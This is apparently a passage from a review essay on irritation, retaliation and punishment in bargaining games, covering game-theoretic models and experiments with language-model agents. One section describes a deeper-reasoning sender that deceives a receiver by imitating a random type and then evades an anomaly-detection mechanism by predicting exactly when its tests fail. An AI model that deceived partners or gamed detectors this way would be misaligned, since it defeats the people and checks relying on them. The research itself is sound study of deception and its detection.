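1. In round 2, the researchers force the trustee to make a poor return when the investor expected half. The investor's weight rises from 0 to 0.5. The trustee has not yet seen any reaction, so its estimate stays at 50%.
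2. In round 3, the investor retaliates by investing less. The trustee now puts the chance that the investor is irritable at 58%.
3. In round 4, the trustee returns more than the investor expects, because further irritation would cost it future investments. A return like this lowers the investor's weight by 0.5.
4. In the remaining rounds, the trustee avoids irritating the investor again until the very end of the game, when there is little future investment left to protect.

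The researchers then repeated the simulation with players that were almost certain their partner could not be irritated. The opening moves were the same, but the trustee did not recognise the low investment in round 3 as a reaction to its own behaviour and did not try to repair the relationship. The investor's weight rose to 1, investments stayed low, and both players earned far less than they could have.

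The pattern also holds on average across the 200 simulated exchanges for each pairing in an earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2017). Trustees that allowed for irritation received almost the same investments from irritable and calm investors, but had to return more to the irritable ones. With unaware trustees, the irritable investors' weights rose quickly and fell only when a trustee happened to make a good return. Irritability therefore earned investors better treatment when the trustee anticipated it, but otherwise led to a breakdown. Similarly, in the frustration model, a quick temper protects a responder only if the proposer knows about it.

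A fully irritated investor can prevent its own recovery, because if it invests nothing, the trustee has nothing to return and cannot make amends in that round. If both players are irritable, retaliation may spread, because a low investment can disappoint and irritate the trustee.

### How well the irritation model fits people

Hula and colleagues fitted the model to earlier data from 93 pairs of people. All the investors were healthy, while 55 of the trustees had borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves sudden losses of trust. In one pair, the trustee returned little in round 3 and the investor sent nothing in round 4. The same thing happened in rounds 6 and 7. The trustee persuaded the investor to keep investing small amounts by returning a generous amount in round 8, and then kept everything in round 10.

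The researchers' previous model could not account for these sudden breaks. It produced an investment of zero in 11% of simulated runs for round 4 and 13.5% for round 7, compared with 43% and 53% for the full model. Part of this improvement came from risk aversion, an investor's tendency to value money she keeps more than money she might get back, which the researchers had added along with irritation. According to the earlier version, risk aversion alone raised the figure to 23%.

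The full model assigns a typical probability of 43% to the choice an investor actually made and 47% to the choice a trustee actually made, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. Converting the other reported measures of fit to probabilities shows how much each addition to the model contributed.

| | Previous model | With risk aversion | With irritation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 27% | 38% | 43% |
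| Trustees | 32% | 39% | 47% |

Irritation accounts for about a third of the improvement in fit for investors and about half for trustees. This is good evidence that some players changed how they behaved after a disappointment, but weaker evidence for the model's exact rule. The model fits seven parameters to each person's ten choices, and these percentages measure how well it fits those same choices. The full model also scored better on measures that penalise extra parameters, so the improvement is less likely to be only overfitting.

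Individual estimates of irritability are less reliable. When the researchers simulated players with known settings and tried to infer those settings from the players' choices, they sometimes classified irritable players as calm because their partners had not provoked them. Similarly, the choices of a person who never received a poor return give little information about how she would have reacted to one.

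The fitted model also suggests why trust broke down more often with some trustees. Hula and colleagues called trustees perilous if they felt no guilt about earning more than the investor, started out almost certain that the investor could not be irritated, or both. The label fit 60% of trustees with borderline personality disorder and 29% of the others. Once the researchers separated perilous trustees from the rest, average investments and returns no longer differed significantly between the clinical and healthy groups. This supports the idea that failing to anticipate irritation hurts people too. However, the researchers defined the category after examining the data, and it also includes trustees who may have exploited the investor deliberately.

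### How a deeper reasoner deceives a shallower one

A player's disappointment depends on what it expects, and a clever partner may be able to manipulate those expectations. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) simulated this in a repeated ultimatum game. Like Hula and colleagues before them, they used the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP), a framework for agents that plan while modelling each other.

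Depth of mentalising is how many layers of reasoning about other minds an agent can handle. An agent of depth −1 does not model its partner. An agent of depth 0 assumes its partner has depth −1, and an agent of depth 1 assumes its partner has depth 0. The deeper agent can therefore simulate how the shallower one learns and decides, but the shallower agent has no model of the deeper one and mistakes it for one of the simpler types it knows.

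In each of the game's 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit, in tenths. The receiver has depth 0 and knows two kinds of sender. A random sender makes every possible offer with equal probability. A threshold sender starts close to zero, raises its offer after rejections until it reaches its limit, and repeats an offer once the receiver has accepted it. The threshold sender values a deal at 1 minus the offer minus a threshold ψ of either 0.1 or 0.5, so it can gain from offers of up to 0.9 or 0.5, respectively.

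The receiver does best to reject a threshold sender's low offers early on, because rejection leads to better offers. It should accept anything from a random sender, because rejecting an offer has no effect on the next one.

A sender of depth 1 takes advantage of this by pretending to be random. It begins with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would rarely make. Suppose the first offer is 0.5 and the receiver initially considers the random type and the two threshold types equally likely. A random sender makes this offer with probability 1/11, or about 9%. If threshold senders choose as randomly as the receiver does, each makes it about 0.4% of the time. After this one offer, the receiver is 91% sure that the sender is random.

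The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A threshold sender would have repeated the accepted offer, so the cut doesn't look like a threshold sender's behaviour either. The receiver keeps accepting because, by its calculation, a random sender is exactly as likely to make a given run of low offers as any other run of the same length. On average, the sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected when ψ was 0.1 and 70% more when ψ was 0.5. Random offers average half, so the sender would keep about 0.70 or 0.85 of each unit.

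### Detecting a partner that fits no known type

The receiver cannot work out what the sender is doing, but it can detect that something is wrong. Twelve random offers, for example, should vary and add up to roughly six units. Alon and colleagues built this idea into the ℵ-mechanism, which checks the sender's behaviour against every sender type in the receiver's model.

For each type, the receiver simulates many possible sequences of offers and the total reward it would have earned from them. It then applies two tests. One measures how far a standard compression program, gzip, can shrink the list of actual offers. A repetitive list shrinks more than a varied one, so repeated low offers look unlike random ones. The other test compares the receiver's total reward so far with the simulated totals. A type remains plausible only if

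q<sub>δ</sub> ≤ c ≤ q<sub>1−δ</sub> and Q<sub>ω</sub> ≤ R ≤ Q<sub>1−ω</sub>

Here c is the compression ratio of the actual offers and R is the receiver's actual total reward. The limits are percentiles of the simulated values, so with ω = 0.1 the total must lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Larger values of δ and ω make the tests stricter. (Alon and colleagues at one point describe a small ω as the strict setting, but their algorithm works the other way round.)

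A type that fails either test in any round is excluded for the rest of the game. When no types are left, the receiver rejects every later offer. Game theorists call this a grim trigger, a policy of punishing forever after one violation.

The threat works because designers have fixed the response in advance, as with the Sanctioning Agents in Diplomacy. It also depends on the sender knowing about the mechanism, which it does in these simulations.

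#### Payoffs with and without the mechanism

Under the mechanism, the sender still deceives the receiver by imitating a random sender, and does so more convincingly because it can predict exactly when the tests will fail. It varies its offers and gives away enough to keep the receiver's total within the permitted range. When staying within the limits no longer benefits it, it lets the tests fail, which effectively ends the game. With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

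The ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's can fall even when the receiver earns less. Suppose that without the mechanism, the receiver accepts 0.2 in all 12 rounds. It earns 2.4 and the sender earns 9.6, a ratio of 4. Suppose that with the mechanism, the receiver instead accepts three offers of 0.4 and then rejects all later offers. It earns 1.2 and the sender earns 1.8. The ratio falls to 1.5, but the receiver earns half as much as before.

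Such losses occurred in the simulations, in which Alon and colleagues tried five values each of δ and ω. Against deceptive senders, the receiver's average reward ranged from almost zero to almost 0.5 per round. With some settings, the receiver earned less than half as much from the sender with ψ = 0.1 as it did without the mechanism. The sender with ψ = 0.5 took part only when the settings were lenient, because otherwise it would have had to make offers that had negative value to it. Alon and colleagues count its refusal to take part as successful deterrence. This prevents exploitation, but the receiver also loses the small offers it would otherwise have accepted.

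The benefit of punishment depends on how the sender can respond. A sender that would still gain from making more generous offers may make them, while one with little room to improve its offers may leave.

#### The cost of false alarms

Strict settings also punish senders that really are random. With ω = 0.1, such a sender's total should have about a 20% chance of falling outside the permitted range in each round, and one failure permanently excludes its type. If the rounds were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 12 rounds would be 93%. The true risk is lower because each total includes the previous one, but it is still above 20%.

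In the simulations, strict settings made the receiver classify genuinely random senders as impostors and reject all their offers. This punishment was futile because random senders do not respond to rejection. No single setting was best against all the senders, because the receiver needed to be very lenient with random senders and the best settings for the two deceptive senders also differed.

The receiver may also raise a false alarm because its list of types is incomplete. An honest partner with an unfamiliar idea of fairness could fail every test, just as a deceiver would. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism can overreact to simple errors in the receiver's model or to a partner's random mistakes. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a measure of how well each type fits. If the players could communicate, a warning might change the sender's behaviour before permanent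 punishment begins.

Switching to a harmful policy suits only some games. Alon and colleagues also tested a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. When an agent detected an opponent that reasoned more deeply than it did, it chose the move with the best guaranteed result. The opponent had been winning 2 points per round, and afterwards both earned 0. The agent was purely defending itself, since it gave up nothing to stop the exploitation.

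### A disappointing payoff or unexplained behaviour

The irritation rule responds to a move that is worse than expected, even if the player understands why its partner made it, whereas the ℵ-mechanism responds when the player can no longer explain its partner's behaviour. The two overlap because one of the ℵ-mechanism's tests is also based on rewards, although it uses the running total and allows for some variation. The following table applies both rules to the same kinds of behaviour.

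| Partner's behaviour | Irritation rule | ℵ-mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| One move slightly worse than expected | Weight rises by the full ζ | Usually no alarm |
| Poor offers from a known stingy type | No further rise once the player expects them | No alarm |
| Low offers from a sender that seems random | Weight rises with each disappointing offer | Alarm once the offers or the total look unlikely |
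| Much better treatment than any known type would give | Weight falls | Alarm, unless the designer removes the upper limit on reward |

The irritation rule would probably react sooner to the deceptive sender. A receiver that believes it is facing a random sender expects 0.5 on average, so an offer of 0.2 is disappointing even if it is consistent with that belief. But for the same reason, the rule also reacts to harmless variation. Suppose each of a partner's moves is equally likely to be better or worse than expected. An investor with an irritability of 0.5 would have an average weight of 0.44 after three rounds, approaching 0.5 in a longer game. Good moves cannot take the weight below zero, so an early run of them does not protect the partner against later bad luck.

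An irritated player calms down after better moves, so a partner that has done nothing wrong can recover from a false alarm. The ℵ-mechanism allows for more random variation before it reacts, but its punishment is permanent. Alon and colleagues cite irritation in the trust game as one inspiration for their policy and describe total non-cooperation as a blunt and deliberately self-destructive response. Neither rule identifies why a return was poor or why behaviour was strange. The poor return might be due to chance, and the strange behaviour might come from a harmless type of partner that the agent has never met.

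### Expressed anger and escalation in human disputes

Records of human disputes show how people respond to each other's anger, but not whether a learning agent would do the same. Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, analysed 2,025 text conversations in which people played a buyer and a seller arguing over a basketball shirt. The buyer was told that the wrong shirt had arrived, and the seller was told that the buyer had ordered an ordinary shirt. They had to settle a refund, two negative reviews and demands for an apology. Either could end the dispute by walking away, though a good settlement could earn a bonus of up to $3.

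The pairs failed to reach agreement in 19% of the disputes, compared with 3% in an earlier collection of negotiations over camping supplies. Failure was much more common when participants reported that they or their partner had expressed frustration. In the quarter of disputes with the most reported frustration, 33% ended without agreement, compared with 6% in the quarter with the least. "Frustration" here has its everyday meaning, not the formal one from the previous section.

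The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to label the emotion in each message. Buyers began angrier than sellers whether or not the pair later reached agreement. In disputes that ended without agreement, sellers responded angrily and both sides became angrier. In disputes that ended in agreement, sellers mostly stayed calm and the buyers' anger faded. These sellers also expressed more compassion at the start, and buyers tended to respond with compassion too.

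This resembles the simulated trust game, where a better response after retaliation repairs the relationship and a poor one worsens the breakdown. Anger differed between successful and failed disputes almost immediately after the first exchange, well before either person walked away, so it was not just a reaction to the final failure. However, the researchers did not control how angry anyone was. Some sellers may have been both angrier and less willing to compromise from the start, in which case their anger would predict failure without causing it.

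Emotional language was also related to how people felt afterwards. In some comparisons, the GPT-4o labels explained more than 40% of the variation in participants' satisfaction with aspects of the dispute, such as the fairness of the process or the relationship with the other person. In earlier research on ordinary negotiations, the figure was about 5%. Rakshit and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the greater role of emotion in disputes. Better labelling also contributed. On a sample of the same disputes, the older model's labels explained 11% of the variation on average, and GPT-4o's explained 27%.

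The effect of anger may also depend on whether the parties have a relationship to protect. Rakshit and colleagues cite research in which expressing anger led the other side to compromise in negotiations over a new deal but provoked retaliation in disputes. In the disputes they studied, the sale had already gone wrong and each person had accused the other of deception, so their results are more relevant to a bargaining relationship that has broken down than to a first low offer.

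## How language-model agents respond to unfair offers and betrayal

A language-model agent may refuse an offer because the offer is unfair, because the agent was prompted to be angry, or because people in its training text refuse such offers. In bargaining experiments, most of these agents accept low offers at least as readily as people do. But in a game where they watch one stranger treat another unfairly, they punish much more often than people do. There is little evidence that they retaliate for harm to themselves, and the most direct test is a single short run of a game in which players choose how much to produce.

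### Low offers in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six language models released between 2023 and 2025 for the smallest share they would accept as responder. The sum to split was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. They described the proposer as either a person or another AI model, and asked the model being tested either to decide for itself or to advise a human responder. Each question started a new conversation, so the models had no history with the proposer.

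The table gives the smallest acceptable share as a percentage of the sum. The values for $10 and $10,000 come from a straight line fitted to the answers. The last column shows how many more percentage points the model demanded from a human proposer than from an AI.

| Model | Average | At $10 | At $10,000 | Extra demand from a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.0 | 5.9 | 14.1 | −14.9 |
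| Gemma 3 (27B) | 11.8 | 20.4 | 3.1 | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 16.5 | 23.7 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 36.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | 12.8 |
| Mistral (7B) | 46.7 | 46.1 | 47.3 | 1.7 |

People demand 27.1% on average in the meta-analyses that Schank and Miller summarise, so four of the six models would accept less than people usually do. GPT-5 mini answers almost exactly as a payoff maximiser would, whatever the sum. Mistral's demands average about half but vary widely.

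Gemma and DeepSeek demand a much smaller share of larger sums, which fits the finding by Oosterbeek and colleagues that people reject fewer offers when more money is at stake. Llama 3.3 demands a larger share of larger sums, but only when it decides for itself and the proposer is another AI. Its fitted threshold then rises from about 2% of $10 to about 53% of $10,000, but stays below 8% in its other three roles. Neither a fixed dislike of inequality nor payoff maximisation would produce this pattern, so the wording of the prompt probably matters a great deal.

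People tolerate lower offers from computers than from other people, but the models as a group do not show this pattern. When Llama 3.2 decides for itself with $10 at stake, the lowest offer it accepts is about 14% from another AI and about 58% from a person. Llama 3.3 accepts lower offers from people than from AIs.

These answers are thresholds that the models stated before any offer arrived. In the experiment by Aina and colleagues, people who decided in advance were more willing to accept greedy offers. The thresholds therefore show what a model treats as acceptable in general, but may not predict well how it would react to a particular low offer.

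In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) put an actual offer to 17 open models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek. The proposer offered the responder €8 of €40. Most prompts also gave the agent a personality, at one of five levels from cooperative to ruthlessly selfish. Overall acceptance rates stayed between 75% and 92%, although individual models varied widely. In the experiment by Buskens and colleagues, people rejected a third of offers of the same 20% share. The two experiments differed in stakes and procedure, but together with the thresholds they suggest that many models accept low offers at least as readily as people do.

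### Rejected trades among three players

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people, two language models (the May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and Bayesian agents in a longer bargaining game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Everyone values a green chip at $0.50, but each player has private values for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00. Each player proposes three trades, and a trade goes through if at least one of the other two players accepts.

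In the three-colour version, groups of people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain, and language-model groups achieved 62%. The Bayesian agents reached 74% to 80% across versions. They proposed trades that strongly favoured themselves, and the other Bayesian agents often refused. People proposed trades that looked fairer, but they also met more refusals than the language models did. The language models made cautious, generous proposals, which other copies of the same model usually accepted.

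A refusal in this game may cost the responder nothing. Suppose a player asks for two green chips, worth $0.50 each, in return for one blue chip. A partner who values the blue chip at $0.90 would lose $0.10 by accepting, so she does better to refuse. If the player asks for only one green chip, she would gain $0.40 by accepting, and refusing could count as costly punishment. A rejection rate that combines the two cases can't show whether anyone paid to punish.

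Language models also received proposals only from other language models. Their high acceptance rate may mean that these proposals were generous, and it does not show that they would have accepted the trades the Bayesian agents proposed.

### One forced betrayal and one concession

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested how an agent responds to a betrayal and then to a concession. The agents played a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce, so the result concerns competition between firms rather than bargaining over offers. The researchers ran the agents on Google's Gemini Pro and cited the February 2026 documentation for version 3.1.

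An agent that produces x<sub>i</sub> while its partner produces x<sub>j</sub> earns x<sub>i</sub>(15 − x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>). If both produce 5, each earns 25, and neither can earn more by changing only its own quantity. If both produce 3.75, each earns 28.1. Both agents started at 5 and had cut production to 3.75 by round 5.

In round 6 the researchers forced one agent to produce 5.625, the most profitable quantity against a partner that stays at the cooperative level of 3.75. The other agent produced 5. In round 7 they forced the betrayer down to 2.5, and the victim returned to 3.75. A single large concession was enough to restore cooperation immediately.

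We can measure the retaliation by comparing the victim's reply with what a selfish agent would have done. The table shows what each agent earns in one round if the betrayer produces 5.625.

| Victim's quantity | Victim earns | Betrayer earns |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 (keeps cooperating) | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| 4.69 (best for its own payoff) | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| 5 (its actual reply) | 21.9 | 24.6 |

The victim's reply reduced the betrayer's payoff by 7.0, but a reply that maximized the victim's own payoff in that round would have reduced it by 5.3. Only the remaining 1.8 is costly punishment, for which the victim gave up about 0.1. Even this may not have been meant as punishment, because both agents had produced 5 in round 1, and an agent that abandoned cooperation and returned to its opening quantity would have made the same move.

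#### What the fitted weights add

Yao and colleagues explain the agent's moves by supposing that it maximises

V<sub>i</sub> = π<sub>i</sub> + θπ<sub>j</sub> − (γ/2)(x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>)²

The weight θ measures how much the agent cares about its partner's payoff, and the researchers interpret it as trust. The weight γ measures how much it dislikes producing a different quantity from its partner, which they interpret as a concern for fairness and stability. The best choice under this formula satisfies

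15 − 2x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub> − θx<sub>j</sub> − γ(x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>) = 0

Substituting the agent's 5 and the betrayer's 5.625 into this equation gives γ = 1 + 9θ. Yao and colleagues set θ to 0, obtain a γ of 1, and conclude that the betrayal destroyed trust and set off a fairness motive. However, a θ of 0.1 and a γ of 1.9 fit the move just as well, because one move is not enough to determine two weights.

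In round 7, θ reportedly returned to 1 and γ to 0. With those weights and a partner producing 2.5, the agent would have produced 5, but it produced 3.75. The reported weights fit only if the agent expected its partner to produce 3.75 again. Round 6 has a similar timing problem, because the agents normally choose simultaneously, but the calculation treats the victim's quantity as a reply to one it had already seen.

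The weights mostly redescribe the agents' moves. Yao and colleagues used the same runs and the agents' written reasoning to derive their rules for how the weights change, so the close match between rules and behaviour isn't an independent test. The formula also doesn't include any desire to harm. The Sanctioning Agents in Diplomacy put a negative weight on the betrayer's success, but here the agent only stops helping its partner and moves closer to its partner's quantity.

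The prompt may also have included an instruction to retaliate. Yao and colleagues give an example of their cooperative prompt, written for a different game about bidding for a shared resource. It includes instructions to match a low bid and to punish exploitation by bidding high in the next round. The betrayal test may have used a similar prompt.

In the bidding game, an agent did tolerate a slightly higher bid from its opponent. The agent had bid 0.1 and its opponent 0.2, which earned the agent 0.57, more than the 0.50 it had earned when both bid 0.5. In its written reasoning, the agent considered the 0.90 that each would earn if both bid 0.1, and it kept its bid low to encourage the opponent to follow. This suggests some sensitivity to future payoffs, but again the prompt had explained the advantage of low bids.

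### Punishment outside bargaining

#### An observer who pays to punish

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied third-party punishment, which is not retaliation because the punisher has not been harmed. One player divides 30 points with another, who must accept the split. The split is either 15:15 or one of five unfair ones, from 16:14 to 20:10. An observer with 10 points may then give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to nothing. Each round involves new players, so punishing cannot bring the observer better treatment later.

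Researchers tested GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in June and July 2025. They created 1,017 agents from each model and compared them with 1,017 people. All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. For example, if a person punished in 30% of cases, odds 12 times as high would mean punishing in about 84% of cases.

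People punished more as the split became more unequal, but the models' punishment jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then changed little as the inequality grew. So the models would often destroy the divider's 16 points over a difference of 2, even though the player with 14 gained nothing.

The models also responded less than people did to how many points they had to give up to punish. People punished less as that number rose. So did o3-mini and the two DeepSeek models, though less strongly, while GPT-3.5 punished more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, took the loss of points into account more than the other two did. The models' weaker response may be partly because people's points were worth money, though only 0.01 yuan each, while a model's points were just numbers in a prompt.

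These results fit poorly with how readily models accepted low offers in the ultimatum game. However, the two experiments used mostly different models, and a responder gives up its own share by rejecting an offer, while an observer that punishes has no stake in the split.

#### Punishment received and punishment given

Players in a public-goods game can retaliate if they are able to punish one another. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran such a game with Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. Players can then spend 1 token to remove 3 from another player.

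Teo concludes that the agents do not retaliate, because the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was close to zero at every model size. It ranged from −0.13 at 7 billion parameters to +0.12 at 14 billion.

This evidence is weak because the punishment prompt that Teo prints lists what each player contributed that round but not what punishment the agent has received. An agent can't respond to a punishment it doesn't know about. The rules also keep punishers anonymous, so even an agent that knew it had been punished would have had to guess who did it. When the software could not read an agent's answer, it recorded a punishment of zero, an error that can hide a real relationship and lower the total.

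The results on whom the agents punished are more informative, because the prompt did include the players' contributions. The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors more than low contributors, while the 32-billion model punished them less. Teo argues that punishing generous players is a reflex, because it already appears in round 1, before anyone has been hurt. The 1.5- and 14-billion models did show this pattern in round 1, but the 7-billion model punished low contributors in that round.

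Punishment did not increase cooperation among these agents. In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, the option to punish raised final contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the agents, contributions were 0.3 to 2.3 tokens lower with punishment than without it.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025) tested punishment in a donor game, where players give resources to strangers after seeing how those strangers treated others. Groups of 12 agents played over ten generations, and each generation passed the strategies of its most successful half to new agents. When costly punishment was an option, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to reach higher levels of cooperation, but those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, also from 2024, did not. Whether punishment helps therefore depends on the model, and perhaps on whether successful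 strategies can spread.

### Emotion that a model reports

Liu and colleagues asked the agents to rate, from −100 to 100, how unpleasant or pleasant they felt after seeing each split. The prompt did not specify which emotion to report. After unfair splits, all four models gave more negative ratings than people did.

In most models, less pleasant emotion ratings were closely related to more punishment. After allowing for cost, the correlation was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with −0.19 for people. GPT-3.5 punished often, but its correlation was only −0.10. As punishment became more expensive, the part of the effect of unfairness that ran through emotion weakened in people but strengthened in the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

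A model could produce such correlations without anything like anger affecting its decision. If it has learned that an unequal split is wrong, it may rate the split badly and punish the divider for the same reason. Liu and colleagues therefore removed the rating in a second study. Both people and models punished more often when they had to report their emotions. Compared with people, the increase was larger for GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models and about the same for o3-mini.

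Liu and colleagues consider this the first causal evidence that language models use emotion to guide moral decisions. The experiment does show that asking for the emotion rating changes the decision. But a language model bases each part of its answer on the text before it, so a lenient decision would be less consistent with a strongly negative rating it had just written. A useful control would have the model rate something unemotional about the split, such as how equal it is, before deciding. If punishment rose just as much, emotion would not be needed to explain the effect.

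The second study does not rule out an association inherited from training text, although they also argue that it does. A model could learn from the same text that people who express anger tend to punish, and it would apply that lesson when a prompt asks it to express its feelings.

### Emotion that a prompt assigns

Other researchers choose which emotion to induce. In *Sparks of Rationality*, inducing sadness or disgust before an ultimatum offer raised rejections of unfair splits in most of the models tested. Earlier experiments had found that these emotions also raised rejections in people. Emotional text can therefore change how a model responds to an unfair offer, but this does not establish that an unfair offer produces the emotion.

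The effect was far larger in *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026), in which language-model buyers and sellers negotiated the prices of 350 real products. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2025 or earlier. In each negotiation, the buyer and seller ran on the same model, and each was assigned one of five emotions or none.

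Angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39% of negotiations, compared with 28.91% for happy buyers and 15.33% for buyers with no assigned emotion. The rates are low partly because half of the negotiations had no price acceptable to both sides, as the buyer's budget was only 80% of what the product had cost the seller. If both sides obeyed their limits, at most 50% of all negotiations could succeed. Refusing was correct in the half with no acceptable price because there was no gain to give up. In the other half, the buyer could afford 20% more than the retail price, and angry buyers lost nearly every feasible deal by refusing.

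The researchers assigned the buyer's anger before the seller had made an offer, so it was not a response to anything the seller had done, although the buyer seemed willing to lose a bargain to hurt the seller. The prompt also told the buyer to display the emotion throughout the conversation, which discouraged it from calming down. In the human disputes that Rakshit and colleagues analysed, a buyer's anger often faded when the seller stayed calm.

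The sellers' concessions strengthen this objection. Sellers lowered their prices almost three times as fast for angry buyers as for happy ones, yet 87% of negotiations with angry buyers ended in rejection. If buyers were retaliating for poor offers, they should have become less likely to do so as the offers improved. Continued refusal despite large concessions fits better with an agent acting out a role than with retaliation.

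Part of the angry role was an instruction to "Respond firmly; resist aggressive discount requests; reinforce value," which suits a seller much better than a buyer. Luca and colleagues also tried a version that named the emotion without this instruction. Averaging their results for each pair of emotions gives about 0.41% for angry buyers and 28.9% for happy buyers, almost exactly as before. The word "anger" was therefore enough to stop most deals. Testing whether these buyers can also retaliate would require keeping the assigned emotion the same and varying how the seller treats them.

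### Imitation, instructions and strategy

Araujo and Uhlig conclude from the models' written explanations that repeating answers from published experiments played little or no part in their responses. They also warn that such explanations do not reliably show how a model reached its answer, so they are limited evidence against imitation.

The third-party game provides better evidence that models do not simply copy how often people punish, since a model that did would not treat a 16:14 split almost like a 20:10 split. The models may instead have learned the rule that unfairness deserves punishment, which people state more often than they follow. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that models apply a learned rule with little adjustment to the situation. This would explain why the models respond weakly to the cost of punishing, since people who state the rule seldom mention that cost.

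The same rule should lead models to reject an offer of 20%, but most accept it. However, writing about the ultimatum game also includes the standard solution, that a responder should take any positive amount, and many of the explanations that Araujo and Uhlig collected repeat this argument. Imitation can therefore explain both punishment and acceptance, depending on which text a prompt leads the model to imitate, which makes it hard to refute. Games with unfamiliar rules, like the chip-trading game, are a stricter test because models have less text to draw on.

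Instructions change some decisions more than others. When Ferraz and colleagues moved the assigned personality from the least to the most selfish, the share of proposers who offered an equal split fell from 91% to 17%. Acceptance of the 80:20 offer changed much less. The instruction gives the responder no clear direction, because a ruthless character has a reason to punish but also a reason to accept, since €8 is better than nothing. Liu and colleagues gave each agent the profile of a human participant, including a score for sensitivity to injustice, which may have encouraged some agents to punish. By contrast, Teo found that calling the sanction a "punishment", a "fee" or a "deduction" had no consistent effect on contributions.

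Strategy cannot explain the third-party punishment, since the observer never meets the same players again. It more plausibly explains the response to betrayal, since each agent would earn about 3 units more per round by restoring cooperation than in the selfish equilibrium. Near the end of another run of that game, a Gemini agent became less cooperative, and in the final round it chose the quantity that was best for itself, as a strategic agent would. By contrast, the largest Qwen model kept contributing its usual amount in all but one of the settings tested, even when Teo's prompt announced the last round.

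The models' offers also cast doubt on whether they strategize carefully. When Llama 3.3 played for itself against another AI, it offered about 92% of $10, although as the responder it would have accepted about 2%. An agent that expected its opponent to think as it did would have offered far less. Mistral, advising a person on how to divide $10 with an AI, once recommended giving away $9 to make acceptance more likely. Both models seem to overestimate the risk of rejection, and they rarely weigh it against the money they give up. Unlike Tran and Yu's work on pricing, none of these experiments trained the models on the game's payoffs, so the models had no chance to learn that smaller offers would succeed.

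Newer models may behave more strategically. GPT-5 mini, the newest model in Araujo and Uhlig's comparison, demanded the least as a responder, and the reasoning models in the third-party game were more sensitive to cost. Teo also describes a benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which capable models stopped cooperating in the last round. If this trend continues, punishment that brings no later benefit should become rarer, and punishment that protects future payoffs could become more common. However, the comparisons mix models of different sizes from different developers, so age and reasoning ability may not be the cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most recent model in any of these experiments, and the only evidence on how it handles betrayal comes from one forced deviation in one game.

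## Accident or intent: when the other party may not have meant the loss

In the previous section's forced betrayal, the victim could see exactly how much its partner had produced, but in many bargaining relationships an agent sees only its own loss. Suppose a buyer and a supplier have agreed to share the revenue from a joint sale, and the buyer's share is smaller than expected. Sales may have been poor, or the supplier may have kept some of the money. The buyer has to decide whether to retaliate without knowing which happened.

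### How sure an agent should be before it punishes

Let p be the probability that the supplier is guilty. Punishing costs the buyer c. If the supplier is guilty, punishing brings her a benefit g, for instance because the supplier stops cheating. If it is innocent, punishing does her harm k, for instance because the supplier takes offence and leaves. She can therefore expect pg − (1 − p)k − c from punishing and nothing from letting the loss pass. Punishing is better when

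p > (c + k)/(g + k)

To illustrate with invented numbers, let c = 1, g = 4 and k = 2. The threshold is then 3/6, or 0.5.

To find p, she needs to know how often the supplier cheats and how often losses happen by accident. Suppose the supplier cheats with probability 0.2, cheating always causes a loss, and an honest supplier's sales fall short with probability a. After a loss, the probability that the supplier cheated is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8a).

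| Accident rate a | Probability of guilt after a loss | Expected gain from punishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.27 |

The buyer punishes in a steady market, where accidents are rare, and holds back in a volatile one, although the supplier is equally likely to cheat in both.

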